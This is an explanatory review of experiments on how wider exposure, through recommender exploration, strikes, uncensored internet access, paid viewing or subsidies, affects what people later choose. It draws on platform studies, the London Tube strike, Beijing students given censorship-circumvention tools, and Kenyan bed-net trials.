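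A second Netflix study suggests that better targeting can widen viewing by itself. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment on 8.5 million subscribers. For 60 days, one group kept an old version of the recommender while the other got every improvement Netflix released. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles played by 1.2%, and lowered the concentration of viewing by 1.2%.

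Most of the shift was from the top 5% of titles to those between the 50th and 95th percentiles of popularity. The less popular half barely gained. Aridor and colleagues argue that better algorithms need less data to match a title with its audience, but that the least popular titles still have too little. This suggests that exploration is most needed for titles that hardly anyone has tried, since better prediction does little for them, though the experiment didn't test exploration itself.

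### What engagement and revenue leave out

These experiments show that a platform can explore without losing too much and that exploration can increase its users' activity. They provide much less evidence about people whose past choices were constrained, partly because the results are averages. If 90% of Taobao's shoppers bought 1.2% more and the poorest 10% bought 1% less, having all started with the same number of purchases, total purchases would rise by 0.98%, the same figure as in the long test. The total would also rise by 0.98% if every shopper bought 0.98% more.

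Purchases also depend on what people can afford, so a company that judges exploration by revenue will tend to explore for people with money to spend. Netflix avoids this problem because subscribers pay nothing extra for each title, but its data cover only people who already subscribe.

Google's system creates interest summaries only for users who have watched enough videos, so the comparison leaves out people with very short histories. The large gains among casual users are a hint that these people may have the most to gain. The system also bases new topics on old ones. If the grocery app worked this way, a household that has only ever bought soup and pizza might get suggestions for ramen and calzone.

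Higher engagement also doesn't show whether people discovered things they would have liked anyway or whether the recommendations changed their preferences. The tests measured behaviour only while the new recommendations were running, not what people chose afterwards.

A platform could learn more about constrained users by varying price and exposure together. The grocery app could show spinach at the normal price to some low-income households, at half price to others, and not at all to a third group. If households bought it only at half price, the obstacle was the price. If the platform had varied only the recommendations, it would have concluded that these households didn't want spinach.

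## What users go on to choose after a period of wider exposure

A few platform experiments kept collecting data for weeks or months after the extra exposure ended. When a change lasted, users may have discovered or acquired a taste, or their feed may have stayed different because the recommender had learned from their responses.

### A campaign that told people to go to bed

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. To discourage late-night viewing, the platform had 28 celebrities, including actors, singers and comedians, record clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep.

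The recommender scores every video for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a small bonus to the scores of the sleep clips for a random 10% of users. The bonus applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. Each user therefore got at most one boosted clip, while the app shows an average user about 400 videos a day.

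Luo and colleagues followed 200,000 users, half of them from the boosted group, through the campaign and for eight weeks afterwards. Most of the boosted group never got a clip, because they weren't using the app at that hour or because other videos still scored higher. A clip reached 18.5% of the boosted group and 2.3% of the comparison group.

During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group than in the comparison group, and total use was 2.18% higher. The table shows how the gap changed over time. Its figures for the campaign week are slightly lower than these because they come from weekly rather than daily data.

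| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.82% | +2.07% |
| Week 1 after | +6.93% | +0.86% |
| Week 4 after | +4.95% | +0.94% |
| Week 6 after | +4.80% | +0.85% |
| Week 8 after | +3.60% | No clear change |

These averages include everyone who never got a clip. For people who got one because of the boost, the researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% of the panel's average. About a third of the panel never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, which lowers that average, so the increase was probably a smaller percentage of the recipients' own usual late-night viewing.

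The message may have worked on a few people. Among users who hadn't opened the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the boosted group, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

### How one clip could change a feed

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign forced the recommender to explore. In their account, the platform had been showing some users less celebrity-related content than they wanted and had too little data to correct its estimate of their interest. The campaign showed these users a celebrity and they responded. The recommender learned from their responses and kept showing them related videos after the bonus ended.

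Their model explains why ordinary use wouldn't have corrected the error. Let θ be the share of celebrity content that would suit a user best, and m₀ the platform's current estimate, which is also the share it shows. New data move the estimate part of the way towards the truth, to

m = m₀ + ω(θ − m₀),

where ω lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the data are more informative. Changing the recommendations has a cost, such as retraining the system, so the platform does it only if m differs from m₀ by more than some threshold. Smaller differences fall within what the researchers call the inaction zone, and the platform keeps its old policy.

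Suppose the ideal share is 10%, the platform shows 2%, and the threshold is 2 percentage points. If ω is 0.1 for ordinary data, the estimate rises by only 0.8 points, which is too little to change the feed. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate rises by 4 points and the platform shows 6%. It keeps showing 6% after the campaign because the new estimate doesn't depend on the bonus.

The model doesn't explain why responses to a single clip would be so informative, and Luo and colleagues call the effects unusually large for such a small change. One test of the account also gave it only weak support. The researchers sorted users into five groups by how much celebrity content the platform had recommended to them before the campaign. They expected the largest changes in the middle groups, among users whose tastes the system had only partly learned. The celebrity share of recommendations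 rose most in the second and third groups, by 1.13% and 1.71%, and hardly changed in the group that had been getting the most. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The theory could also have fitted a result in which the largest changes came among users who had been getting the least celebrity content, since the system might have underestimated their interest the most.

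### Which videos gained and lost

The feed changed well beyond celebrity videos. The table compares the boosted group with the comparison group over the eight weeks after the campaign.

| Category | Share of recommendations | Number of videos watched |
|---|---|---|
| Games | +3.89% | +8.81% |
| Anime | +2.45% | +4.45% |
| Sports | +1.34% | +4.27% |
| Celebrity entertainment | +0.58% | +3.29% |
| Current affairs and news | −1.29% | +0.81% |
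| Cars | −1.79% | No clear change |
| Books | −2.41% | −0.64% |

The shifts in share are small in absolute terms. Games made up 3.92% of recommendations in the comparison group, so a relative increase of 3.89% raised their share to about 4.07%. Books lost both share and views. News also lost share, even though people watched slightly more news videos than before, because their viewing of other categories grew faster.

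Games gained far more than celebrity entertainment did, which would be odd if the recommender had learned that people wanted more celebrity videos. Luo and colleagues explain this by the links between categories. The categories that gained the most after the campaign tended to be those that had already appeared more often in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content.

### Whether the recommender or the users changed

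The clips might instead have worked as advertising, since seeing a favourite singer can make someone want more videos like it. To test this, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that the user watches.

The recommender directly controls the first part, which is what gets recommended. The second part, the share of recommended videos that users watched, rose in almost every category, and the increase had no clear relation to how close the category was to celebrity content (p = 0.23). If the clips had advertised celebrity-related content, this share should have risen most in the closest categories. Recommendations did increase most in those categories (p < 0.001). The researchers think the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category.

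Live-stream viewing, which the short-video feed doesn't control, didn't change. If the clips had just made people fonder of the app, it should have increased too.

These tests make advertising a less likely explanation, but they don't establish that the recommender changed first. Recommenders adapt to their users, so if a week of late nights had given people more of a taste for games, their feeds would have shifted towards games as well. People may also have started going to bed later. Because the recommender takes the time of day into account, this could change their mix of videos even if the system had learned nothing new about them. It would also fit with late-night use staying higher after the increase in total use had faded.

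The platform could have tested these explanations by leaving the campaign week's responses out of the training data for a random half of the boosted users. If late-night use had stayed higher only among users whose responses were kept, that would have shown that the recommender's learning was the cause.

### An appetite the campaign was meant to curb

If Luo and colleagues are right, the campaign succeeded as exploration because it uncovered demand that the platform had missed. The recommender then met that demand, so people stayed up later, which the campaign was meant to prevent.

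The recommender had data on what people watched at 2 a.m., but not on whether they were glad about it the next morning. It also could not act on the celebrities' request, and processed the clip as another video that some users had responded to. A preference learner that uses viewing time as its measure of success will count this outcome as an improvement, whether or not the users would agree.

The same thing could happen on the grocery app. Suppose the first page shows a famous pastry chef advising people to snack less, and the household stops to read. If the app then recommends the chef's cakes, it may correctly predict what the household will buy but undermine their attempt to eat better.

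The study didn't measure sleep or well-being, so it can't show whether users were worse off. Some may have enjoyed the extra videos and slept late. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately use campaigns like this to find hidden demand, but acknowledge that this conflicts with using them to protect users. They say a platform that only wanted people to sleep could have kept responses to the clips out of its training data. It would also have needed to track late-night use for several weeks, because the campaign would have looked successful if judged only by how many people the clips reached.

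### Podcasts, films and music

Other experiments found that the effects of wider exposure persisted less. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) tested podcast recommendations on Spotify, and *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2023) tested ways of offering more varied films on the site MovieLens. Two smaller studies introduced people to unfamiliar music: *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022) and *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022).

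| Study | Participants | Random difference | Duration | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | 852,937 Spotify subscribers new to podcasts | Personalized or popular podcasts | 2 weeks, then 11 weeks of follow-up | Little or nothing |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,859 active MovieLens users | A broad list of films, a broad list with a diversity slider, or neither | 6 weeks, then 3 months of follow-up | More visits by some users, but no clear change in the variety of films |
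| Liang and Willemsen | 338 Spotify users, of whom 251 finished | A first playlist closer to the user's tastes or more typical of a new genre | 6 weeks, with no later follow-up | A slight shift towards the genre by the last session |
| Porcaro and colleagues | 110 listeners in southern Europe | More or less varied electronic music | 4 weeks, then 4 weeks of follow-up | Some change in attitudes |

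In the Spotify experiment, every user got a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For one group, a model chose the podcasts based on each user's music history. The other group got the podcasts most popular among people of the same age, gender and country. Personalization raised the number of podcasts people played by 28.9%, though from a very low base of 0.077 per user over two weeks.

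Holtz and colleagues also looked at podcasts that people started from other parts of the app, such as the search page or their own library. Someone who has acquired or discovered a taste should look for podcasts without a prompt. Plays from these pages rose by 10.5% during the experiment, but this effect also shrank quickly or vanished once the experiment ended. The researchers conclude that the brief exposure had no lasting effect on what people looked for.

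The later weeks are weaker evidence than the early ones, because Spotify gave everyone the personalized shelf in late May, less than a month after the experiment, and the comparison group could then catch up. The experiment shows only that personalizing the introduction to podcasts made little lasting difference. It can't test whether introducing people to podcasts had a lasting effect, because both groups had podcasts recommended to them from the start.

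Spotify chose each user's podcasts from data collected before the experiment and didn't update the selection while it ran. The Chinese platform's recommender kept learning, and the effect lasted there. This is consistent with persistence depending on the recommender, but the two services differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only weak evidence.

On MovieLens, people rate films they have watched and get suggestions for others. Sun and colleagues divided users by how varied their past ratings were, then gave some a broad list drawn from 24 clusters of films and others a five-level slider to set the variety themselves. Among users with less varied past ratings, those given either feature continued to visit more often after it was removed. The broad-list group logged in 5.7 times a month and the slider group 6.2 times, compared with 4.3 times for users given neither.

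Users whose histories were already varied seemed to do worse with the broad list. In the follow-up period, they saved 0.52 films per visit to their wish lists, versus 0.88 in the comparison group, and they tended to give films lower ratings.

Visiting more often doesn't show that people's tastes have broadened, and Sun and colleagues report no significant difference between the interfaces in the variety of films people rated afterwards. Their measure of variety may be poor, though, because users classed as less varied scored higher on it in the follow-up period than the others did. With seven measures, two kinds of user and three pairs of interfaces, there were also 42 possible comparisons for that period. At the researchers' loosest significance threshold, 10%, chance alone would produce about four significant results, and they report nine.

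Unlike clicks, ratings give some evidence of what people choose outside the site, since people watch the films elsewhere. But MovieLens bases most of its recommendations on users' ratings, so the experiment may also have changed what the site suggested later. The site could have tested whether the users themselves had changed by showing all groups the same list of films during the follow-up.

The participants in the study by Liang and Willemsen each picked a new genre to explore, most often classical. A tool scored every track in the genre as

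w × fit with the user's tastes + (1 − w) × how typical the track is of the genre,

and made a playlist of the best ones. The researchers randomly set w to 0.8 or 0.2 for the first playlist, and users could adjust it in the three later sessions. The starting value influenced the setting people chose in the second session, but this effect then faded.

Even so, by the last session the tracks that people played most on Spotify had moved slightly closer to the genre. The shift was larger for people whose first playlist had been more typical of the genre. Some of the shift may just reflect plays of the playlists themselves, since the researchers had asked people to listen to them. The shift was also larger for people who used Spotify less, which fits this explanation because the playlists would have made up more of their listening.

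Spotify's recommender may also have contributed to the change. When participants used a playlist to find more music in the genre, they most often used Spotify's suggestions based on that playlist. Liang and Willemsen say they can't tell whether their tool or something else caused the change. A second measurement a few months later would have shown whether people still played the genre when they were no longer asked to.

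Porcaro and colleagues studied people who mostly didn't know or like electronic music. Participants went four weeks without any recommendations, listened to a daily mix on weekdays for four weeks, and then went another four weeks without recommendations. The researchers report that varied recommendations made people more open to the genre and weakened their preconceptions about it, both good and bad.

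The study asked people directly about their attitudes, so its results are less likely than those of the other experiments to be explained by a change in what an app displayed. But a person can be open to electronic music and never play it. People who were paid to listen to 20 mixes may also feel they should say something nice about them. Both groups heard electronic music, so comparing the randomly assigned groups tests the effect of variety within the genre, not of hearing the genre at all.

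### Holding one side fixed

Researchers can find out whether the user or the recommender changed by holding one of them fixed. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used bots in place of people. Some bots copied the viewing of real users, while others followed fixed rules for choosing among YouTube's recommendations. Because a bot's tastes can't change, the second kind shows where the recommender leads by itself. They conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, and that recommendations, if anything, have a moderating influence. This finding applies to ordinary use of the site, not to what people watch after a period of unusual exposure.

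Researchers can also intervene on the recommender instead of the user. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Yu and colleagues, who nudged YouTube's algorithm to recommend more news. The share of news rose by 12 percentage points in people's feeds and by 16 points in what they watched. Changing the feed can therefore change viewing substantially, at least while the change is in place.

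To measure which effects of wider exposure last, a platform could run an experiment after the exposure ends. It would take people who had the extra exposure and similar people who didn't, and randomly give half of each group a feed that uses what the recommender learned from the exposure. The other half would get a feed that ignores that information.

| | Feed ignores the exposure data | Feed uses the exposure data |
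|---|---|---|
| No extra exposure | Baseline | Effect of the recommender's learning |
| Extra exposure | Effect of the change in the user | Combined effect |

The Facebook Watch experiment by Mahajan and colleagues had a similar layout, but they measured the results while the exploratory videos were still running. For the grocery app, the bottom-left cell would be a household that has had its month of cheap vegetables and now sees the same first page as before. If the household searches for spinach anyway, it has changed.

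## A laboratory test, a train strike and an uncensored internet

A lasting change in behaviour is easier to interpret when no recommender is learning from people at the same time. This was roughly the case in an online game about fictional fruit, during a strike on the London Underground, and in an experiment that gave students in Beijing uncensored internet access. Each time, people could reach options they had never tried, and researchers observed whether they tried them and what they chose later.

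### Buying fictional fruit

Models of preference discovery predict that people will not discover some of their tastes, because trying something new has a downside. Delaney and colleagues tested this in February 2018 with 646 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

Participants played 10 or 20 rounds. In each round they could buy three or six items, choosing from bread and whichever of ten fictional fruits were on sale. Bread always earned 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but participants began with a guess at it, which could be off by up to 25 points for some people and 49 for others. Buying a fruit once revealed its true value for the rest of the game. The points were converted into money, about $4.80 per person.

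Suppose a fruit has a guessed value of 45, and guesses can be off by up to 25. No fruit is worth less than 50, so its true value must lie between 50 and 70, with an average of 60. Trying the fruit instead of bread loses 5 points on average, but the fruit has about a one in four chance of beating bread. If the fruit is on sale in half of the rounds, a player who can buy three items gains about 1 point per later round from knowing its value, so the trial is worthwhile with five or more rounds left. For a player who can buy six items, three remaining rounds are enough.

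By the end of the 20-round game, participants had tried about 87% of the goods, counting bread, although 98.5% had been on sale at some point. Half had tried everything, compared with 16% in the 10-round game. Across both games, 36% of participants with the larger budget tried everything, compared with 27% of those with the smaller one, as the theory predicts. After 20 rounds, 42% of participants had still not tried at least one fruit that was better than bread.

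In the last of the 20 rounds, participants earned 95.4% of the points they could have earned, but someone who bought only bread would have earned at least 81%. Participants lost some points through carelessness, since in 21% of choices they bought something they knew was worse than another item on sale. But people whose final choices matched their beliefs exactly did no better than the others, so ignorance of the untried fruits must explain part of the loss.

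The evidence that participants tried too little is less clear. Three-quarters of those with 20 rounds tried nothing new in the last five, but by then there were often too few rounds left for a trial to be worthwhile. Better evidence comes from the first round, when those with 20 rounds tried no more fruits than those with 10, even though they had more to gain from early trials. This suggests that they didn't give later rounds enough weight.

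Participants also became too pessimistic about the fruits they hadn't tried, as Delaney and colleagues had expected. The starting guesses were right on average, but by round 20 participants undervalued these fruits by an average of 15 points.

Nobody advertised the fruits, and the researchers fixed each person's values for them, so persuasion and preference change were impossible. The experiment therefore isolates how discovery stalls when tastes are fixed, but it can't show that people's tastes for real fruit are fixed.

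### A strike on the London Underground

On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations at least part of the time. Many commuters had to find another way to work, and some kept using it after the strike. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (2015), Larcom, Rauch and Willems used travel-card records to estimate how many did.

Londoners used rechargeable Oyster cards for about 80% of their journeys at the time. Each card has its own number, and the system records where and when its owner enters and leaves the network. Larcom and colleagues selected 18,113 cards whose owners had travelled in the morning rush hour on every non-strike working day between 20 January and 14 February and on at least one strike day. They then compared commuters the strike had affected with those it hadn't.

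The two groups are hard to tell apart because the records don't show where people change trains. A commuter whose first and last stations stayed open may still have needed a new route, so the researchers tried several definitions of the groups. The middle column of the table covers only the 6,946 commuters who had made exactly the same journey every day before the strike. It gives the share of affected commuters who were making a different journey on 14 February, minus the share among unaffected commuters.

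| Who counts as affected | Extra share who had switched | Time saved per journey, relative to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Made a different journey during the strike | 5.4 points | 1.2% |
| Usual first or last station closed | 2.6 points | 0.5% |
| Journey at least 20% longer or shorter during the strike | 1.2 points | 0.5% |

Larcom and colleagues prefer the definition in the first row, which is the basis for the claim that about one in twenty commuters found a better route. They argue that the other definitions put many affected people in the comparison group, which hides part of the effect.

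The first definition has its own problem, because it depends on what commuters chose to do. Someone who started a new job in early February would have made a different journey both during the strike and after it, and would count as having discovered a better route. Station closures are closer to random, since commuters had no say in them. The true share may therefore lie between one in forty and one in twenty. The time saving in the first row is also uncertain, because more than half of it comes from journeys in the comparison group getting slower.

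### Why commuters had missed better routes

All these routes had been available before the strike, so lack of access can't explain why people hadn't used them. One likely reason is the Underground map, which shows the order of stations along each line but distorts the distances between them. Larcom and colleagues cite an estimate that the correlation between distances on the map and real distances is only 0.22. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are 260 metres apart, yet many people pay to take the train between them.

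To test this explanation, the researchers compared real and mapped distances between each station and its neighbours within 2 kilometres. Among commuters whose usual station had closed, those who lived or worked where the map distorted distances more were less likely to return to their old journey. The pattern was less consistent under the other definitions. Commuters on slow lines also seemed more likely to switch, and the map doesn't show speed.

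This looks like discovery. Persuasion is unlikely because nobody was promoting a particular route, and habit is unlikely after only two days. One commuter who had always started from Sydenham station tried Elverson Road during the strike, alternated between the two for a while afterwards, and then settled on Elverson Road.

But the commuters mostly learned facts about trains. They presumably wanted a quick, comfortable journey all along, and found out which route provided one. Delaney and colleagues distinguish this kind of learning from learning about one's own tastes. The two can look identical to a preference learner, since in both cases a person keeps choosing one option and then switches to another that was always available.

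### Whether the strike was worth it

Larcom and colleagues estimate that commuters gained more time from the strike than they lost. Affected commuters lost about 4.5 minutes per journey on the strike days, and afterwards saved about 20 seconds per journey on average. If 5% of them found a better route and used it for four years, those people would need to save at least 37 seconds a day to make up for the time lost during the strike. The estimated saving is 40 seconds a day averaged over everyone affected, including the 95% who did not find a better route.

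A simpler calculation gives the same answer. Each affected commuter lost 18 minutes over four slow journeys, and an average saving of 40 seconds a day makes that up in 27 working days. The station-closure comparison suggests half that saving, which would take 54. But the records end eight days after the strike, so nobody knows whether commuters kept their new routes long enough to make up the lost time. The size of the saving is also a little suspicious. If only one commuter in twenty gained, each of them must have saved over 13 minutes a day on a round trip of about 64 minutes, which is a large saving to have missed before the strike.

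The estimate also leaves out anyone who stayed at home or travelled only by other means on both days, as well as the cost to businesses. Even if the total is positive, most affected commuters lost time. The researchers count a change as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

The researchers calculate that it was rational for commuters to experiment as little as they did only if trying the most promising new route for one day would have cost them more than £380. They find this implausible and conclude that people underestimate the value of experimenting, possibly because they are too pessimistic about untried routes. The participants in the fruit game had the same bias.

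That figure depends on generous assumptions, including a value of about £33 for each hour saved, more than twice the net hourly pay on the average London income the researchers use. With the smaller time saving and ordinary hourly pay, the figure falls to roughly £75. This is still a lot to demand for taking a different train, but a commuter who risks being late for an important meeting might do so. In the published version, Larcom and colleagues say only that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

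### Free access to blocked news

People in the London study already had access, whereas *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) tested what happens when people gain it. China blocks many foreign websites, including those of the *New York Times* and the BBC, but people can get around the block with software that costs up to $25 a month.

In November 2015 the researchers recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing, one of them among the country's best. They set aside 331 who already used such software and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups:

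- 185 students got nothing.
- 328 got encouragement to read foreign news, but no way to reach the blocked sites.
- 313 got free use of a fast, reliable tool for 18 months.
- 650 got both the tool and the encouragement.

The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and pointed out that foreign outlets often reported sensitive events differently. For the next two, they received four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Each correct answer paid $2.50, up to $10 in total.

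Access alone had almost no effect on news reading. Only 55% of the students who got the tool without encouragement activated it, even after repeated reminders. By comparison, 86% of students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Students who used the tool spent over an hour a day on foreign sites, mostly ones like Google, YouTube and Facebook, and fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites.

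The newsletters made no visible difference either, but the quizzes did. While they ran, students who had activated the tool and received the encouragement spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site. They kept reading for the remaining 13 months of the experiment, without further payment. Encouragement added an average of 3.4 minutes a week across everyone given the tool, including those who never activated it, and 6.7 minutes among active users.

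These are small amounts, though paying subscribers in the United States averaged about 13 minutes a week. The students also seemed to read for the news itself. Their reading time was 157% above average in the week that news broke of the Panama Papers, leaked records of offshore wealth.

When the free subscription ran out, Chen and Yang offered to renew it for $4.50 a month, with a minimum of three months. About 23% of the students who had received both the tool and the encouragement paid, and 52% expected to keep their access, either through this tool or by buying a different one. Students who had received only the tool renewed significantly less often, although nearly 21% said they intended to. Almost none of these students read foreign news, so they must have valued the tool for other things. In the groups that had never had the tool, fewer than 1% bought it.

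Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." The experiment suggests that telling them isn't enough, because students received newsletters showing them where to look but didn't look until someone paid them. However, the newsletters always came before the quizzes, so they may have helped the quizzes work.

### Whether students learned or were won over

Chen and Yang think that students had undervalued foreign news until they read it. The students rated how much they would learn from a foreign report after reading a Chinese one on the same story. Those given both the tool and the encouragement raised their ratings, while students without the tool kept rating foreign reports low. Like the greedy learner, a student who thinks a newspaper is worthless doesn't read it and so never finds out if they are wrong.

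Fear of the authorities is a less likely reason for the lack of interest, since $2.50 probably wouldn't overcome it. The students knew that the tool logged their browsing, and most still used it to visit pornographic sites at least once. This shows that they weren't easily embarrassed, but they could still have feared the state.

The group that received encouragement without access helps to separate discovery from persuasion. Its members read the same newsletters, but their views of the media hardly differed from those of students who had received nothing. So the researchers' endorsement didn't change students' minds by itself, and the change seems to have required reading the newspaper.

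Reading may have both informed and persuaded the students, and there is good evidence that they learned from it. On a quiz about seven recent events that the Chinese media had not covered, students with the tool and encouragement got 0.9 more answers right. They were also more likely to have heard of real protests, but no more likely to have heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which the researchers had made up.

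Their trust in China's central government also fell by 1.58 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and they were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. Some of these changes may have been reasonable responses to new facts, but not all of their beliefs became more accurate. They predicted that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 at about 3,046, while students without this exposure predicted about 3,363. The index closed at 3,307. One stock index in one year is thin evidence, but it suggests that reading the newspaper did more than correct mistakes.

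Chen and Yang say they can't distinguish informing from persuading, because they have no independent measure of the truth. They also can't rule out that students formed a habit, or that students only had to get past the initial difficulty of opening a foreign news site. Either could keep students reading even if they had learned nothing about the newspaper's value. Chen and Yang's best evidence that habit isn't the full explanation is that students' ratings of foreign news also rose.

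### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Unlike students behind a firewall, American television viewers can switch to a channel they never watch whenever they like. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, studied regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, who rarely watched its more liberal rival CNN. In September 2020 they paid a random group of these viewers to watch CNN for a month. The journalism magazine CJR (2022) reports that the group had over 300 members, who earned $15 an hour and watched nearly six hours of CNN a week. At that rate a viewer could earn more in one week than the Beijing students could from all four quizzes.

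The viewers learned from CNN and their attitudes became more moderate, as the paper's title indicates. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction points out that the researchers hadn't told anyone to stop watching Fox, so these changes may not have come from replacing one channel with the other.

Broockman and Kalla call part of what they found "partisan coverage filtering", in which a channel reports a story or leaves it out depending on whether it helps the channel's side (Picot interviews them about it in *Priority Theme Spotlight*). A Fox viewer who hears on CNN about an event that Fox left out has learned something. But CNN can filter too, so a month of watching it may also shift people's views through what it leaves out.

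People can learn from CNN without wanting to watch it. According to PolitiFact, Broockman said that partisan media has power partly because its consumers "don't want to watch alternatives". If Fox viewers already had a fair idea of how much they would enjoy CNN, a month of paid viewing would confirm it, and they would go back to Fox when the payments stopped. The Beijing students had much more to learn about the *New York Times*. To measure lasting demand as Chen and Yang did for foreign news, the researchers would need to count the hours of CNN that people watched after the payments ended.

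### People who could afford to carry on

None of these people were deprived in the sense most relevant here. The commuters already had jobs and travel cards. The Beijing students could have bought cheaper software before the experiment, and 22% of the participants at the more selective university had already done so. In the fruit game, participants with the smaller budget earned a few dollars less.

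People with fewer advantages may gain more from a trial. Chen and Yang found larger effects on knowledge and attitudes among students from poorer households, perhaps because those students had fewer other ways to get uncensored news. But they tested many subgroups and advise caution, and even the poorer students were at university in Beijing.

All three groups could also continue with the new option once they knew they liked it. A household that finds it likes spinach may not be able to keep eating it if it lacks money or a nearby shop. Subsidized trials among poor households are closer to this situation, because the price goes back up when the subsidy ends.

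## Subsidized trials of new technologies

Economists have followed several subsidized trials among poor households for a year or more. Some led to lasting demand, but in others, people ended up refusing the product or not using it.

### Deciding whether to try

People discover some properties of a technology only by living with it. A laboratory can measure how much smoke a stove gives off, but a family finds out how much upkeep it needs by cooking on it for months. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called this learning by using. It makes many new technologies experience goods. A household deciding whether to try one can use a simple rule, which is to go ahead if

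expected benefit + value of information > price + expected cost of failure.

Suppose a water filter costs $3 and lasts one season. A family thinks there is a one in four chance that the filter will suit them, in which case it is worth $8 a season. Otherwise it is worth nothing, and they waste $1 worth of time on it. The expected benefit in the first season is $2. If the filter suits them, they can buy another next season and come out $5 ahead, so the information from trying it is worth a quarter of that, or $1.25. The total expected benefit is $3.25. The expected cost is $3 for the filter plus $0.75 for wasted time, or $3.75, so the family doesn't try it.

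Any discount above 50 cents changes the decision. If many such families try the filter at $2 and the price then returns to $3, about a quarter of them will buy another and the rest won't, and both groups will have made the right choice.

The information has value only if it might affect a later purchase. Dupas (2014), in *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, notes that the information is worth nothing to people who expect the product to be either unaffordable or free later. A family that expects no later chance to buy the filter would need a discount of more than $1.75.

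### Why a good bet can be too risky

The rule treats a dollar lost as cancelling out a dollar gained, which is wrong for people close to hunger. Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak (2014), in *Under-investment in a Profitable Technology*, capture this with the utility function

u(c) = (c − s)^(1−σ) / (1 − σ),

where c is consumption, s is the least a person can survive on, and σ measures aversion to risk. As c falls towards s, each further loss hurts more, without limit.

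Suppose s is 450 taka a month, Bryan and colleagues' estimate of what 1,000 calories a day cost in rural Bangladesh in 2008. A farm worker could look for temporary work in a city. The trip has a 50% chance of success, which would leave each family member with 200 taka more that month after travel costs. If it fails, each has 100 taka less. The average gain is 50 taka. The table shows expected utility, multiplied by 1,000, with σ set to 2. Figures closer to zero are better.

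| Choice | Family living on 600 taka each | Family living on 1,000 taka each |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | −6.7 | −1.82 |
| Go without help | −11.4 | −1.78 |
| Go with a loan of 100 taka each, forgiven if the trip fails | −4.8 | −1.58 |
| Go with a gift of 100 taka each | −4.4 | −1.50 |

The better-off family makes the trip without help, while the poorer one stays at home, even though both face the same possible gains and losses. A family living on 550 taka per person would refuse to go no matter how much it might learn, because a failed trip would reduce it to the survival level. For the poorer family, the loan is nearly as good as the gift, because most of the value of either comes from protecting the family if the trip fails.

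This obstacle differs from the ones that make poor people discover fewer of their tastes in the model by Delaney and colleagues. In that model, a failed trial means they miss a better meal, but it never threatens their survival.

### Bed nets in Kenya

In 2007 Dupas began an experiment with a new bed net, the Olyset, in Busia, a district of western Kenya where malaria spreads all year. The net is sturdier and less stuffy than older ones, and its insecticide lasts the net's whole life of four to five years. Local people had no way to find this out, because no shop sold it. When 23 shops had the chance to stock it, they wouldn't pay more than $1.50 wholesale because they expected little demand.

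In the first phase, 1,120 households in six rural areas got vouchers for an Olyset at a price Dupas set at random, from nothing to 250 Kenyan shillings ($3.80). The highest price was about two days' pay for casual farm work. Households had three months to use the voucher at a local shop.

Of the households offered a free net, 97.5% took it, compared with about 30% when the price was above 100 shillings and 7% at 250 shillings. People who paid more were no more likely to use their net than people who paid less or got one free.

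A year later, Dupas returned to four of the six areas and offered every household an Olyset for 150 shillings ($2.30). Of the households first offered a price above 50 shillings, 13.7% bought one. The rate was about 7 percentage points higher, or about half as high again, among those first offered a price of 50 shillings or less, but the difference was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

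The comparison probably understates how much the trial raised people's opinion of the net, because most households in the cheap group already owned an Olyset and were buying a second, while most of the others were buying their first. By the end, about 17% of the cheap group had bought two, compared with 6% of the others. Some households bought the second net to store, though, since second nets were more likely to still be in their packaging months later.

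Roughly four in five households in the cheap group didn't buy again. Many already had a net that would last for years, and the new one cost more than a day's pay, so this isn't evidence that they disliked the net. Of the households that had bought the first net, 90% said it was better than their earlier ones. At first 26% of them mentioned its protection against illness as a reason, and after a year 40% did.

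### What neighbours learned

Neighbours' nets also influenced purchases. In the first phase, a household was 22 percentage points more likely to buy a net if all the other study households within 500 metres had been offered the low price than if none had. People could hear from a neighbour that the net was comfortable, or see that it was sturdy.

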